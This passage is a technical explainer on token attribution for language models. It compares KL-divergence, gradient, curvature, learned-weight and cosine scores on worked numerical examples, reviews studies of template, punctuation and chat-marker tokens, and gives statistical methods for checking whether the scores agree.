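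Suppose B is 0.6 for "capital", 0.3 for "currency" and 0.1 for "population" in "What is the capital of Italy?". The model answers "Rome" with probability 0.9 if the word is "capital" and 0 otherwise. The average probability of "Rome" is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, so the score of "capital" is ln(0.9/0.54) = 0.51.

The average includes the original token, so the denominator is at least B(original) × P(r | p) and A_i can't exceed −ln B(original). If the surrounding words made "capital" 99% certain, its score would be at most 0.01, even though replacing it with "currency" would change the answer. The method measures how much the answer depends on information that the rest of the prompt doesn't already provide.

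This limit partly explains one of the paper's main observations. In tests with seven prompts and eight models, tokens with scores near zero generally had few plausible substitutes. Some of this pattern follows from the formula, since a highly predictable token can't have a large positive score in any model. GPT-2 and GPT-Neo were exceptions to the pattern, and the researchers interpret this as a sign that the two models' training had not fully converged.

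The score applies to one fixed response, so it is not a KL divergence. Averaging it over responses sampled from the full prompt would give the KL divergence between the full prompt's responses and those of the substitutes. For a single response, the score can be negative, which means the substitutes make the response more probable on average than the original token does.

One such token was "age" in "Passage", the word that introduced a text about the Cassini space probe. Llama 3.2 1B Instruct had given the right year, 1997, in a muddled reply. When the researchers replaced "age" with "entence", producing the non-word "Passentence", the model gave a clear answer.

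The final question mark in "When was the Cassini launched?" scored near zero in the same model, whereas Melamed and colleagues found high scores for final punctuation. The results aren't directly comparable because the models, prompts and formulas differ, but the contrast is what one would expect if deletion scores are high mainly because the sentence loses its ending. The substitutes here included a colon, a comma and the word "in", and "launched in" leads naturally to a response that begins with "1997".

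The method's main drawback is the amount of computation it needs. It tries every vocabulary entry at every position, so an eight-token prompt and a vocabulary of 128,000 require about a million versions of the prompt. The researchers suggest using only the most probable substitutes but leave this to future work. In their tests of necessity and sufficiency on six models, the method usually did better than five established methods or came close to them, but the tests used only seven prompts, which is too few to establish a general advantage.

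### Which distribution comes first

KL(full ‖ changed) is large when the change removes answers that the full prompt made likely. KL(changed ‖ full) is large when the change introduces answers that the full prompt made unlikely. The choice can reverse the ranking of two tokens. Take the prompt "Name a capital city in Italy or France" and these invented probabilities:

| | Rome | Paris | Milan |
|---|---|---|---|
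| Full prompt | 0.4995 | 0.4995 | 0.001 |
| "France" masked | 0.998 | 0.001 | 0.001 |
| "capital" masked | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 |

When the full prompt's distribution comes first in the KL divergence, "France" scores 2.76 nats and "capital" scores 0.69. Putting the changed prompt's distribution first gives 0.68 for "France" and 2.76 for "capital". The ranking reverses because masking "France" nearly eliminates a likely answer, while masking "capital" allows a new one.

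Melamed and colleagues put the full prompt's output distribution first in the KL divergence, as does *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*. This order fits the usual question of why the model gave the answer it did. It also saves computation when the score covers whole continuations, because the opposite order requires new samples for every changed prompt. The opposite order may be more useful to an analyst who wants to know whether a safety instruction prevents unwanted answers, since it gives more weight to answers that appear when the instruction is missing.

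Many removal tests measure only how far the log-probability of the actual answer drops. If p is the output distribution for the full prompt and q is the one for the changed prompt, the drop for an answer y is ln p(y) − ln q(y). KL(p ‖ q) is the average of these drops over all answers, weighted by p(y). If "Rome" falls from 0.9 to 0.5 and "Paris" rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the drops are 0.59 and −1.61, and their weighted average is the 0.37 nats calculated earlier.

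The actual answer therefore accounts for one term in the sum. When its probability is close to 1, that term usually makes up most of the divergence. Otherwise the divergence and the drop in the answer's probability can disagree. If "Rome" stays at 0.5 while the other half of the probability moves from "The" to "It", the drop is zero but the divergence is large. The prompt token then affects how the reply begins, and possibly nothing else.

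Nats are hard to interpret on their own, but Pinsker's inequality relates them to changes in probability:

KL(p ‖ q) ≥ ½ (Σ |p(x) − q(x)|)²

In the example with "Rome" and "Paris", the absolute differences add up to 0.4 + 0.4 = 0.8, so the divergence must be at least 0.32 nats. It is 0.37 nats. HETA's appendix calls the sum of absolute differences the total variation distance, although that name usually refers to half the sum.

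The inequality is most useful for low scores. If deleting a token gives a divergence of 0.02 nats, the absolute differences in probability add up to at most √0.04 = 0.2. Since total gains in probability equal total losses, the probability of any answer or group of answers can have changed by at most 0.1.

Above 2 nats the inequality gives no useful limit, because the differences can't add up to more than 2. A high score doesn't guarantee a large change in probability. Suppose a token has a probability of 0.05 after the full prompt and one in a billion after the changed prompt, and one other token has the rest. The divergence is 0.84 nats, more than twice that of the "Rome" and "Paris" example, although only 5% of the probability has moved.

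### Estimating the divergence from a small change

Deleting every token of a long prompt takes many runs. Liu and colleagues instead use calculus to estimate how the output would respond to a very small change δ in a token's embedding. The divergence is zero when δ is zero and can't be negative, so it has no first-order term. The leading term is

KL(p ‖ p after the change) ≈ ½ δᵀ F_t δ

F_t is the Fisher information matrix for the token at position t. It combines how strongly the final hidden state responds to that token's embedding with how strongly the output distribution responds to the final hidden state. To this order, the KL divergence is the same in both directions.

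Calculating the whole matrix takes a lot of computation, so Liu and colleagues' Fisher Scope uses only the direction in the final hidden state to which the output is most sensitive. It scores each token by the furthest that a small change of fixed length in the token's embedding can move the hidden state along this direction. To score all the tokens, Fisher Scope needs only one backward pass, which calculates derivatives from the output back to the input. In one example, the backward pass took 0.027 seconds, compared with 0.069 seconds for an ordinary forward run.

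Across 1,000 passages, this direction accounted for about 37% of the output's sensitivity to the final hidden state in Llama 3.2 1B, and ten directions accounted for about 65%. The score also omits a factor that is the same for every token in a prompt but can differ between prompts. A Fisher Scope score is therefore suitable for ranking the tokens within one prompt, but it isn't measured in nats.

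They tested the method on six models with 1 to 4 billion parameters, using narrative passages whose last word the model had to predict and German-to-English translations. They replaced the highest-scoring 5%, 10% and 20% of tokens with zero vectors and measured how much less probable the correct word became. The table shows the size of the combined effect on the narrative passages, where larger is better and the standard error is about 0.01:

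| Method | Llama 3.2 1B | Qwen2.5 3B |
|---|---|---|
| Random tokens | 0.26 | 0.29 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.10 | 1.39 |
| Embedding multiplied by gradient | 1.28 | 1.39 |
| Fisher Scope | 1.32 | 1.41 |
| Temperature Scope | 1.32 | 1.55 |

Fisher Scope clearly finds tokens that matter, but its advantage over the simple gradient score is small. Temperature Scope, another of the researchers' methods, measures only how a token affects the length of the final hidden state. It did as well as Fisher Scope on Llama and better on Qwen, so the results don't show that Fisher Scope works because of its connection with KL divergence.

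Liu and colleagues conclude that influence on the full distribution is a better guide to causal relevance than influence on one answer's raw score. Their test supports this only weakly because the differences are small. It also doesn't show how closely Fisher Scope approximates a deletion score, because it doesn't include a method that removes each token and measures the divergence.

A local estimate can be far from the true effect of deleting a token. Suppose "Rome" and "Milan" are the only possible answers, "Rome" has a probability of 0.99, and deleting "Italy" reduces it to 0.01. The true divergence is 4.50 nats. With two answers, the local formula becomes ½ × p(1 − p) × (change in the gap between their raw scores)². The gap changes by 9.19, so the estimate is ½ × 0.99 × 0.01 × 9.19² = 0.42 nats, less than a tenth of the true value.

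The formula also gives the same result whether the gap grows or shrinks. If deleting another token widened the gap by 9.19, the probability of "Rome" would rise further and the true divergence would be only 0.08 nats, but the estimate would again be 0.42. Both tokens would get the same colour, although only the first deletion changes the answer.

These calculations assume that we know exactly how the raw scores change when a whole token is deleted. A derivative has to extrapolate that change from a tiny change in the token's embedding. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their scores describe only the immediate neighbourhood of the input.

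### Curvature and masking in HETA

HETA adds information about curvature, meaning how the slope itself changes as one moves away from the input. Its score for token i is

score = M_i × (0.5 S_i + 0.5 KL_i)

KL_i is the KL divergence between the model's output distributions with and without token i masked. S_i measures the curvature of the target token's log-probability with respect to the embedding of token i. M_i comes from an attention rollout with a correction for vector length, and the values of M_i for a prompt add up to one.

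Multiplying by M_i can reverse the ranking that masking gives two tokens. If we ignore the curvature term, a token with an M of 0.2 and a divergence of 0.2 nats scores higher than one with an M of 0.01 and a divergence of 3 nats. Rollout tends to favour early tokens in a decoder, so HETA may inherit some of that bias.

The paper justifies the curvature term by pointing out that a derivative can be zero even though a larger change would affect the output. Its example is a unit that outputs x₁ + x₂ − 2 if this is positive and zero otherwise. At x₁ = x₂ = 0 the derivative is zero, yet raising x₁ to 2.1 gives an output of 0.1.

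But the curvature at that point is also zero, because the function is flat there. A smooth version, ln(1 + eᶻ), doesn't help much. At z = −5 its slope is 0.0067 and its curvature 0.0066, so both measures make the input look unimportant. Masking would detect the effect if it changed the input enough. The example therefore supports the KL term, not the curvature term.

The paper's experiments compare the complete score with each part on its own. The table gives a perturbation score for GPT-J 6B and the agreement with words labelled as important, measured as F1 from 0 to 1:

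| Score | Perturbation score | Agreement with labels |
|---|---|---|
| Complete HETA | 9.78 | 0.89 |
| KL divergence only | 2.23 | 0.82 |
| Curvature only | 2.89 | 0.68 |
| Attention part only | 3.12 | 0.76 |

The combination did best on both measures, but masking and KL divergence alone came close on agreement with the labels. GPT-4o and GPT-5 produced the labels, although the paper sometimes describes them as human annotations. The labels indicate which words look relevant to the question, and these may differ from the words the tested model used.

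Another reported result can't be correct as defined. To measure how much of the score falls on the relevant part of a text, the researchers scale the text's token scores to add up to one, then subtract the irrelevant part's share from the relevant part's share. The difference should lie between −1 and 1, but they report 4.80 for HETA on GPT-J and 3.60 for the next best method.

HETA doesn't save computation over deletion, because it includes a masking score for each token and adds further calculations. The paper reports that HETA takes about 1.4 times as long as gradient or perturbation methods, and 455 seconds for 1,000 texts of 512 tokens. Masking every token separately would take 512,000 runs, or more than 1,100 per second on a single graphics processor. That is implausibly fast for a model with 6 billion parameters, so the measured version may have masked only some of the tokens.

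## How the scores are linked and where they part

When a vector v is a weighted sum of a prompt's hidden states, simple algebra connects each token's weight with its cosine similarity to v. KL divergence must be calculated separately, and it can rank a different token highest than the other two scores do.

### From weights to cosines

The derivation starts by putting v = Σ w_j h_j into the definition of the cosine:

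cos(v, h_i) = (v · h_i) / (‖v‖ ‖h_i‖) = Σ_j w_j (h_j · h_i) / (‖v‖ ‖h_i‖)

For j = i, the product h_i · h_i is ‖h_i‖². For every other token, h_j · h_i equals ‖h_j‖ ‖h_i‖ cos(h_j, h_i). Cancelling ‖h_i‖ gives

cos(v, h_i) = [ w_i ‖h_i‖ + Σ_{j≠i} w_j ‖h_j‖ cos(h_j, h_i) ] / ‖v‖

The term w_i ‖h_i‖ is the token's own signed, length-corrected weight. The sum adds what the other tokens contribute in the direction of h_i. Since ‖v‖ is the same for every token, it doesn't affect the ranking.

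If the hidden states are all at right angles to each other, the sum is zero and the cosine is the length-corrected weight divided by a constant. Showing the cosines would then add nothing to showing the corrected weights. The squared cosines of such states add up to 1, so any other total means that the states are not all at right angles. For example, two tokens with a cosine of 0.9 each already give 1.62, so their states must overlap.

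Overlap alone doesn't change the ranking. Suppose four states have the same length, every pair has a cosine of 0.9, and the weights are 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 and 0. The cosines with v are then 0.98, 0.96, 0.95 and 0.93. They rank the tokens in the same order as the weights, but the token with weight 0 still has a cosine of 0.93, even though it contributes nothing.

The order changes when some states overlap with the heavily weighted ones more than others do. This is likely in a decoder, because later states contain more context than earlier ones.

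### A three-token example

Take three tokens with two-dimensional hidden states, A = (1, 0), B = (0, 4) and C = (3, 6), and weights of 1, 0.5 and 0. Their weighted sum is

v = 1 × (1, 0) + 0.5 × (0, 4) + 0 × (3, 6) = (1, 2)

and its length is √5, or 2.236. The cosine is 1/2.236 = 0.447 for A and 8/(4 × 2.236) = 0.894 for B. For C it is exactly 1, because (3, 6) is three times (1, 2).

C's own term in the formula is zero, so its score comes entirely from the other two tokens. A contributes a vector of length 1 that has a cosine of 0.447 with C, and B contributes a vector of length 2 that has a cosine of 0.894 with C. Their terms add up to 0.447 + 1.789 = 2.236, and dividing by the length of v gives 1, the highest possible cosine.

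KL divergence also requires a rule that turns a vector into output probabilities. Suppose the only possible answers are "Rome" and "Milan", and the log-odds of "Rome" (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to that of "Milan") are x + 0.5y. For v = (1, 2) the log-odds are 2, which gives "Rome" a probability of 0.881. The table lists the results for each token. A low injection KL is best. The removal KL is the divergence after subtracting the token's contribution from v, and a high value marks an influential token.

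| Token | Weight | Cosine with v | Log-odds of "Rome" | Probability of "Rome" | Injection KL | Removal KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.447 | 1 | 0.731 | 0.067 | 0.067 |
| B | 0.5 | 0.894 | 2 | 0.881 | 0 | 0.067 |
| C | 0 | 1 | 6 | 0.998 | 0.352 | 0 |

A scores highest by weight, B by injection KL and C by cosine similarity. A and B tie on removal, because v becomes (0, 2) without A and (1, 0) without B, and both vectors give log-odds of 1.

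The log-odds in this example are linear, so those of v are the weighted sum of the tokens' log-odds, 1 × 1 + 0.5 × 2 + 0 × 6 = 2. Removing a token subtracts its weight multiplied by its log-odds, which is 1 for both A and B. The weight alone leaves out the log-odds. The injection KL and the cosine both depend on the weights only through v, but the injection KL also uses the token's log-odds, while the cosine doesn't.

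C has the worst injection score even though it favours "Rome" more strongly than v does. A state that makes the model too confident in the right answer also scores poorly, because its output is far from the reference.

With the KL scores ranked from lowest to highest, the Spearman correlation is −1 between the weights and the cosines, 0.5 between the weights and the injection KL, and −0.5 between the cosines and the injection KL. With three tokens and no ties, the correlation can only be −1, −0.5, 0.5 or 1, so we can conclude that the scores can disagree but can't estimate how much they disagree in ordinary prompts.

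### Vector length

B's perfect injection score depends on its length. If we rescale all three states to the length of v, without changing their directions or the weights, they become (2.236, 0), (0, 2.236) and (1, 2). The log-odds are then 2.236, 1.118 and 2, and the injection KLs are 0.003 for A, 0.051 for B and 0 for C. C now ranks first by KL, and B falls from first to last. The correlation with the KL changes from 0.5 to −0.5 for the weights and from −0.5 to 0.5 for the cosines.

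Even after rescaling, the KL can rank tokens differently from the cosine. B's cosine with v is twice A's, but A still reproduces the output better, because the output depends on the direction (1, 0.5) and A contributes more along it than B does at the same length.

The length of v matters too. Doubling every weight in the original example gives v = (2, 4), which leaves all the cosines and the ranking of the weights unchanged. But the log-odds of v rise to 4, and the injection KLs for the original states become 0.241, 0.073 and 0.020, so C is again the best token.

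A real model falls somewhere between the two versions of the example. Llama normalises each state before the attention step, so an inserted vector and a copy ten times as long produce the same attention update. The model then adds this update to the original, unnormalised vector. An update of length 3 at right angles to the vector turns a vector of length 3 by 45 degrees, but one of length 30 by about 6 degrees. A long vector therefore keeps its direction through more layers than a short one, which the updates can soon outweigh.

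Ardoin and colleagues scaled their hand-made vector to a length of 100,000, so later layers probably changed its direction very little. They list a scaling factor of 1.0 for the learned vector, which suggests that they inserted the weighted sum at its own length. If so, training could adjust that length by changing the overall size of the weights. A single token's state has had no such adjustment, so it would be useful to compute the injection KL at both the state's original length and the length of v.

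### A study of template and content tokens

In the three-token example, C equals 3A + 1.5B. A state like this could occur in a real prompt, at a question mark that follows two important words and contains information from both. The patch vector would contain the right information even if the question mark had a weight of zero.

Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying and Analyzing Performance-Critical Tokens in Large Language Models*, examined how models use such positions. They presented the study at the 2026 conference of AAAI, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence. Their prompts contained an instruction, four solved examples and a test case. In one task, each solved example had a news article after "Article:" and its category after "Answer:". The researchers divided the tokens of the examples into three groups:

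- **Template tokens** are the recurring parts of the format, such as "Article:", "Answer:" and the line breaks.
- **Stopword tokens** are punctuation marks and common words such as "the" and "of".
- **Content tokens** are the remaining words of the articles.

In one experiment, the model processed the complete prompt, but the researchers prevented the test case from attending to the states of one group of tokens. Those tokens could still influence the other states in the examples. In another experiment, the researchers deleted the tokens from the text, so no state could contain information from them. Both experiments kept the instruction and the category names.

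The table gives the average accuracy in per cent on six classification tasks. It includes results from the longer version of the study, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2024).

| Model | Full prompt | Content hidden | Content deleted | Template and line breaks hidden | Template hidden, line breaks visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLlama 3B | 58.0 | 57.1 | 44.3 | 34.3 | 54.6 |
| Llama 7B | 74.8 | 72.8 | 54.9 | 37.2 | 62.0 |
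| Llama 13B | 70.4 | 70.6 | 65.1 | 38.9 | 52.5 |
| Llama 33B | 81.6 | 80.1 | 70.4 | 48.9 | 72.4 |

Hiding the content states reduced accuracy by at most 2 points, while deleting the content words reduced it by 5 to 20 points. For Llama 33B, the losses were 1.5 and 11.2 points. Bai and colleagues conclude that the models directly use the template and stopword positions, which already contain information from the content words.

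Some of the loss from deletion may occur because an article without its content words is a string of fragments such as "the . of ,", which could confuse a model even if the missing information were unimportant. Replacing each article with an intact one from another category would be a cleaner test.

The number of tokens doesn't explain the pattern. There are far more content tokens than template tokens, so hiding the content tokens should have done more damage if all positions were equally useful. When Bai and colleagues kept the number of visible positions equal, template and stopword positions gave better results than a random selection, and content positions gave worse results.

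Line breaks account for much of the template effect. The main experiment counted them as both template and stopword tokens, so hiding either group also hid them. When they stayed visible, hiding the template lowered Llama 33B's performance by 9.2 points instead of 32.7. The table's caption says the line breaks were hidden, but the paper's main text, which says they were visible, must be right, because hiding them would have repeated the main experiment. A line break follows each article, so its state can contain information from the whole article.

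Template words also matter for their own meaning. Replacing them with the same random strings in every example lowered Llama 7B's accuracy from 74.8% to 15.5%, below the 25.6% it reached with no solved examples. Llama 33B's accuracy fell less, from 81.6% to 68.2%. A high score for the state at "Answer" can therefore reflect the meaning of the word, the information gathered from the article, or both.

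Deleting every template token from the examples and the test case reduced accuracy to zero for all the models in this comparison. But restoring just the last template token returned the results to their original level. As with the full stop in Melamed and colleagues' experiment, the deletion mainly removed the cue for what the model should write next.

Newer models may be able to rely on more than one set of positions. In Gemma 3 4B, average accuracy on three tasks was 86% with only the template positions visible, 80% with only the stopword positions and 18% with only the content positions. Either of the first two groups was nearly enough by itself, so hiding just one of them would make it look unimportant.

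### Punctuation

In *LLM-Microscope*, Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) measured how much of the preceding text a single token's hidden states preserve. They combined the token's hidden states from all layers into one vector and trained a copy of the model to reconstruct the earlier text from it. Reconstruction worked best from determiners such as "the", prepositions and punctuation, and worst from nouns and adjectives.

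Deleting the punctuation had a small effect by comparison. On MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from many academic subjects, Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 43.0% to 41.9%. The other three models lost between 0.7 and 1.4 points. On a test with long texts, in which the relevant facts were scattered among unrelated passages, the losses were 3 to 5 points.

The two results are compatible. A comma's state may contain a lot of context, but if the comma is missing, the next token can gather the same context instead. Deletion therefore gives the comma a low score, even though its state would be a good source for a patch vector. Successful reconstruction also doesn't prove that the model uses the information at that position when it answers.

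Swapping states tests more directly whether a model uses them. Chauhan and colleagues took the state at the full stop after a sentence such as "Ben is purple" and put it at the full stop after "Dave is nice". They then asked the model whether Ben was purple. In the DeepSeek model, the answer matched the substituted sentence about 60% of the time when they swapped the states at layer 4, and about 20% of the time at other layers. The effect also peaked at layer 4 in GPT-2, but was almost absent in Gemma.

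Which punctuation mark matters also depends on the layer. In GPT-2, the full stops were necessary in layers 0 to 4, whereas the question mark was necessary and sufficient in layer 4 and in layers 7 to 11. The researchers suggest that information moves from the full stops to the question mark around layer 7. An early-layer score might then be higher for a full stop and a late-layer score might be higher for the question mark, although the information originally came from neither.

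Their experiments also reveal a weakness of injection scores. A state can be enough to produce the answer on its own but fail to do so among the other tokens. In layer 4 of GPT-2, accuracy was high when every state except the question mark's was zero, but low when only the full stops' states were zero and those of the question mark and the ordinary words were kept. Chauhan and colleagues suspect that the many other states diluted the information from the question mark.

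These results support the idea that the large weights Ardoin and colleagues found on final punctuation reflect information from earlier words, although the punctuation could also receive large weights because it acts as an attention sink.

### Chat-template tokens

The chat format's special markers differ from the template tokens in Bai and colleagues' study, which were ordinary words and line breaks. How to interpret a marker's score depends on the marker's position.

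A fixed marker before the first word of the prompt always has the same hidden state. A network that calculates each token's weight from that token's hidden state alone therefore gives the marker the same weight every time, and adds the same vector to v. This constant vector may help the model use the patch vector, but a dark colour on the marker carries no information about the particular question. The marker's cosine with v can still vary, because v changes from prompt to prompt.

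Markers after the user's text can carry information from all of it. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the tokens that open the assistant's turn at various points in an answer. It reports that a simple linear boundary could separate harmful from harmless text by the hidden states at these tokens, and that the separation was much clearer there than at the answer's own tokens. The pattern held for several model families, including Llama, Mistral, Gemma and DeepSeek. Because the markers are the same in both kinds of text, the difference between their hidden states must come from the words before them.

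Deleting a marker tests something else, because it also changes the format the model was trained on. *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment* (2026) removed parts of the chat format and compared how safely base models, and the same models after training to imitate another model, responded to harmful requests. The trained models remained less safe in several conditions, especially without the markers for the beginning and end of the text. The effect of removing the role labels, which identify the speaker, varied more between models. A high deletion score for a role label may therefore mean only that the model handles the unfamiliar format badly.

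### Credit for a position or for a word

The injection version of the KL divergence scores the influence of a position, as the weights and the cosine do. To score the influence of a word, the experimenter has to change the text before the model processes it.

| Score | What it credits |
|---|---|
| Learned weight | The position whose state goes into the patch vector |
| Attention weight | The position from which a head reads |
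| Cosine similarity | The position whose state points in the direction of the reference |
| KL divergence after injecting a state | The position whose state reproduces the output |
| KL divergence after hiding or replacing a state | The position, for what the model still reads from it |
| KL divergence after deleting or replacing a word | The word, including its effects through later positions |

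The two kinds of credit coincide only before the first layer, when each vector still comes from a single token.

Whether a score for positions or a score for words is more useful depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to save memory by discarding hidden states needs to know which positions the model reads, and in Bai and colleagues' prompts most of the content positions could probably be discarded. Someone who wants to know which word to change to get a different answer needs a score for the word. The content words in those prompts still mattered, although the model hardly read their positions directly.

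## How to check whether the scores agree

Ardoin and colleagues didn't measure how well their three scores agree, but anyone who can read a model's hidden states can do so.

In 2022, Krishna and colleagues found that popular explanation methods often picked out different features for the same prediction, which they called the disagreement problem. The data scientists they interviewed mostly had no principled way to choose between the methods.

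### Setting up the comparison

1. Choose the prompts, and the output to explain, before looking at any scores. The output can be the next-token distribution after a fixed input such as "Italy", or one fixed answer.
2. Take every score from the same layer and the same list of positions. If the weights and cosines refer to hidden states after layer 12, the removal score should come from hiding or replacing those states too. Deleting words credits the word instead of the position, so it belongs in a separate comparison.
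3. Make a higher number always mean more influence. The injection KL needs a minus sign, while the removal KL can stay as it is.
4. Rank the tokens within each prompt and calculate the agreement for that prompt.
5. Average over the prompts and calculate a confidence interval.
6. Do the last two steps again without the first token and the template tokens, and report both results.

A hidden state with a weight of −0.8 may rank last by weight even though removing it changes the output the most. It makes sense to keep the signs when comparing weights with cosines, and to use absolute values when comparing either with the removal KL, which is never negative.

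Ranking tokens within each prompt matters because pooling them across prompts can show agreement between measures that no single prompt has. Suppose one measure scores two tokens in a prompt 1 and 2, and another scores them 2 and 1. In a second prompt, the first measure scores two tokens 11 and 12, and the other scores them 12 and 11. The Spearman correlation is −1 within each prompt but 0.6 across all four tokens, because both measures give higher scores in the second prompt.

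An average correlation near zero can also hide strong positive and negative relationships. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares twelve methods that score training documents, rather than prompt tokens, by their influence on an output. Some pairs of methods had almost no rank correlation on average, yet one method's scores were good predictors of which of two documents the other would rank higher. Schoenegger and Roth conclude that methods can agree on individual pairs of documents without agreeing on the whole ranking.

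There may be a simpler explanation. Each test case had its own predictor, whose only input was the difference between the two documents' scores. Such a predictor can do little more than keep or reverse the first method's order, so it also succeeds when the second method ranks documents in the opposite order. Suppose two methods put 90% of pairs in the same order in half of the test cases, and 90% in the opposite order in the other half. The average correlation is then zero, but the predictor is right 90% of the time. Plotting the correlation for every prompt would show whether this happened.

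The Spearman correlation between two scores is very noisy on a single prompt. For unrelated rankings of T tokens, it varies around zero with a standard deviation of 1/√(T − 1), which is 0.38 for eight tokens. Averaging over 200 eight-token prompts reduces the standard deviation to 0.027.

Bootstrapping is the usual way to get a confidence interval. With 200 prompts, one draws 200 at random from the set, allowing repeats, and recalculates the average. After 10,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages form the interval. One has to draw whole prompts because the tokens within a prompt share most of their context and aren't independent.

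In *XU-RS*, Achara, Sultana and colleagues (2026) followed this procedure with 100 distinct medical exam questions per model, scoring each token by its influence on a classifier's uncertainty about an answer. A hundred rewordings of one question, like those Ardoin and colleagues used, would give a narrow interval that applies only to that question.

Template tokens alone can make two scores appear to agree. If the scores have a Spearman correlation of exactly zero on eight ordinary tokens, adding two chat markers that come first and second in both rankings raises the correlation to 0.49. Achara and colleagues left out special tokens, formatting labels and punctuation-only tokens. For patch vectors, leaving out punctuation would also discard the final question mark, which often has a large weight, so it is better to report the result with and without these exclusions.

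### What each measure can miss

Spearman correlation gives every place in the ranking the same importance. Most readers of a coloured prompt look only at the darkest few tokens.

Top-k overlap is the fraction of the k highest-scoring tokens that two scores share. For two unrelated scores on a prompt of T tokens, the expected overlap is k/T, which is 25% for the top 5 of 20 tokens. In about 7% of such prompts, unrelated scores still share three or more of their top five tokens, an overlap of at least 60%. The measure ignores the order within the top k, and with k = 5 it treats a token ranked sixth the same as one ranked last.

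Rank-biased overlap compares the rankings at every depth and gives more importance to the top:

RBO = (1 − p) Σ p^(d−1) A_d

A_d is the fraction of tokens that the first d places of the two rankings have in common, and the sum runs over d = 1, 2, 3 and so on. When d exceeds the number of ranked tokens, A_d stays at 1. The analyst chooses p between 0 and 1. The average depth of the comparison is 1/(1 − p), which is two places for p = 0.5 and five for p = 0.8.

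The table applies the measures to rankings of 20 tokens. In the first row, the second score ranks the first score's top token sixth and keeps the others in the same order. In the second row, both scores rank the same five tokens highest, in the same order, but their orderings of the other 15 are unrelated.

| Relation between the rankings | Spearman | Same top token | Top-5 overlap | RBO, p = 0.8 |
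|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top token falls to sixth place | 0.98 | No | 80% | 0.64 |
| Top five identical, the rest unrelated | 0.58 | Yes | 100% | 0.92 |
| All unrelated (average) | 0 | In 5% of cases | 25% | 0.25 |

The first pair of rankings has a much higher Spearman correlation than the second, but a much lower rank-biased overlap. The overlaps are more useful for checking whether two colourings highlight the same words, while Spearman is more useful for checking whether one score could replace another for the whole prompt.

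None of these measures uses the sizes of the scores. Swapping two tokens that are adjacent in the ranking counts the same whether their cosines are 0.9701 and 0.9702 or 0.2 and 0.9. Showing the raw scores beside the ranks helps readers see whether a disagreement involves near ties.

Because the cosines depend on the weights, zero is also the wrong baseline for the correlation between them. To measure how much correlation this dependence creates, an experimenter can shuffle the weights among the tokens, build a new vector from them, and correlate the shuffled weights with the new cosines. A correlation above the shuffled level would mean that the network tends to put its weight on states that resemble one another.

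### Controlling for position

Two scores can agree because both rise towards the end of the prompt, as Ardoin and colleagues observed for similarity to the patch vector. Partial correlation estimates how much agreement is left after accounting for position. If r_xy is the correlation between the scores, and r_xz and r_yz are their correlations with position, then

partial r = (r_xy − r_xz r_yz) / √((1 − r_xz²)(1 − r_yz²))

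Suppose two scores correlate at 0.6 with each other and at 0.7 each with token position. Position alone would produce a correlation of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49 between them. Subtracting this from 0.6 leaves 0.11, and dividing by 1 − 0.49 = 0.51 gives a partial correlation of 0.22. The same formula works for Spearman correlations, which are computed on ranks.

The formula gives no result if a score follows position exactly, as attention flow often did, because the denominator is then zero.

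Partial correlation also misses position patterns that aren't a steady rise or fall. If both scores are 3, 2, 1, 2, 3 along a five-token prompt, they correlate perfectly with each other and not at all with position, so the partial correlation is still 1. Yet the scores might agree only because both are high for the start marker and the final question mark. With many prompts in the same format, one can calculate the average score at each position, counted from the end, and subtract it before comparing the scores. This removes a pattern of any shape that the prompts share.

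A low partial correlation doesn't prove that the original agreement was spurious, because controlling for position can also remove part of what the scores should detect. Later states in a decoder contain information from more of the prompt, and the model may well use them more.

A more direct test is to move the important words. The key word comes last in "Name the capital of this country: Italy" and first in "Italy is the country. Name its capital." If both scores are still high for "Italy" when it comes first, position can't be the whole explanation. If they are high at the end of the prompt instead, they reflect the position or the information that has collected there.

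### Repeating the measurements

Two scores can't agree with each other much better than each agrees with itself. If r_x and r_y are the reliabilities, meaning the correlations between repeated measurements of the same score, the highest correlation to expect between the two scores is roughly

maximum r ≈ √(r_x r_y)

If a removal score has a reliability of 0.65, about the level in Jin and colleagues' replacement data, and learned weights have a reliability of 0.90, the highest correlation to expect between them is √(0.65 × 0.90) = 0.76. A correlation of 0.5 would then be about two-thirds of that maximum. The formula comes from ordinary correlation, so it is only approximate for ranks.

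More replacements raise the ceiling. If one replacement has a reliability r, the average of k replacements has

r_k = k r / (1 + (k − 1) r)

Four replacements per token would raise the reliability from 0.65 to 0.88, and the ceiling to 0.89.

Repeating a removal score means choosing a new replacement word or sampling new continuations. The cosine and the attention weights should come out the same every time for the same model and prompt, apart from rounding. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* notes that graphics processors can give slightly different log-probabilities in repeated runs, even when the generated text is identical, because they don't always add numbers in the same order. This could change the ranking of tokens whose KL divergence is close to zero, which may be most of the prompt. Fixed numerical settings avoid the problem but make the computation somewhat slower.

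Checking whether learned weights are stable requires retraining the network from a new random start. A theorem in *The Attribution Impossibility* (Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads, 2026) gives a reason to expect changes. When two features are nearly interchangeable, equally good models can rank them in opposite orders, so no ranking can be faithful to each model, stay the same after retraining and also put every pair of features in order.

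The hidden states at "country" and the question mark in "What is the capital of this country?" might contain much the same information. If so, one trained network could put a large weight on the first and another on the second, and both patch vectors would work. Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging over many trained models and reporting ties where the order isn't stable. For learned weights, this would mean training several networks, averaging their weights, and giving the two tokens the same colour if their order changes between networks.

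They also tested token scores on DistilBERT, a small encoder, using the average attention that each token received in ten sentences. They made ten copies of the model, changed the attention parameters of each by small random amounts, and found an average Spearman correlation of 0.637 between rankings. Neighbouring tokens often swapped places in the ranking, as "extremely" and "poor" did in half of the copies.

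But the random changes were much larger than those from ordinary training. When Caraker and colleagues instead fine-tuned the model five times with different random seeds, the average correlation was 0.956 after one pass through the data and 0.965 after three. They describe these results as preliminary evidence and don't claim that the theorem covers attention. The higher correlations are probably a better guide to what fine-tuning does to attention scores. The five DistilBERT models all started from the same pretrained model, so a weighting network that starts from random parameters may vary more.

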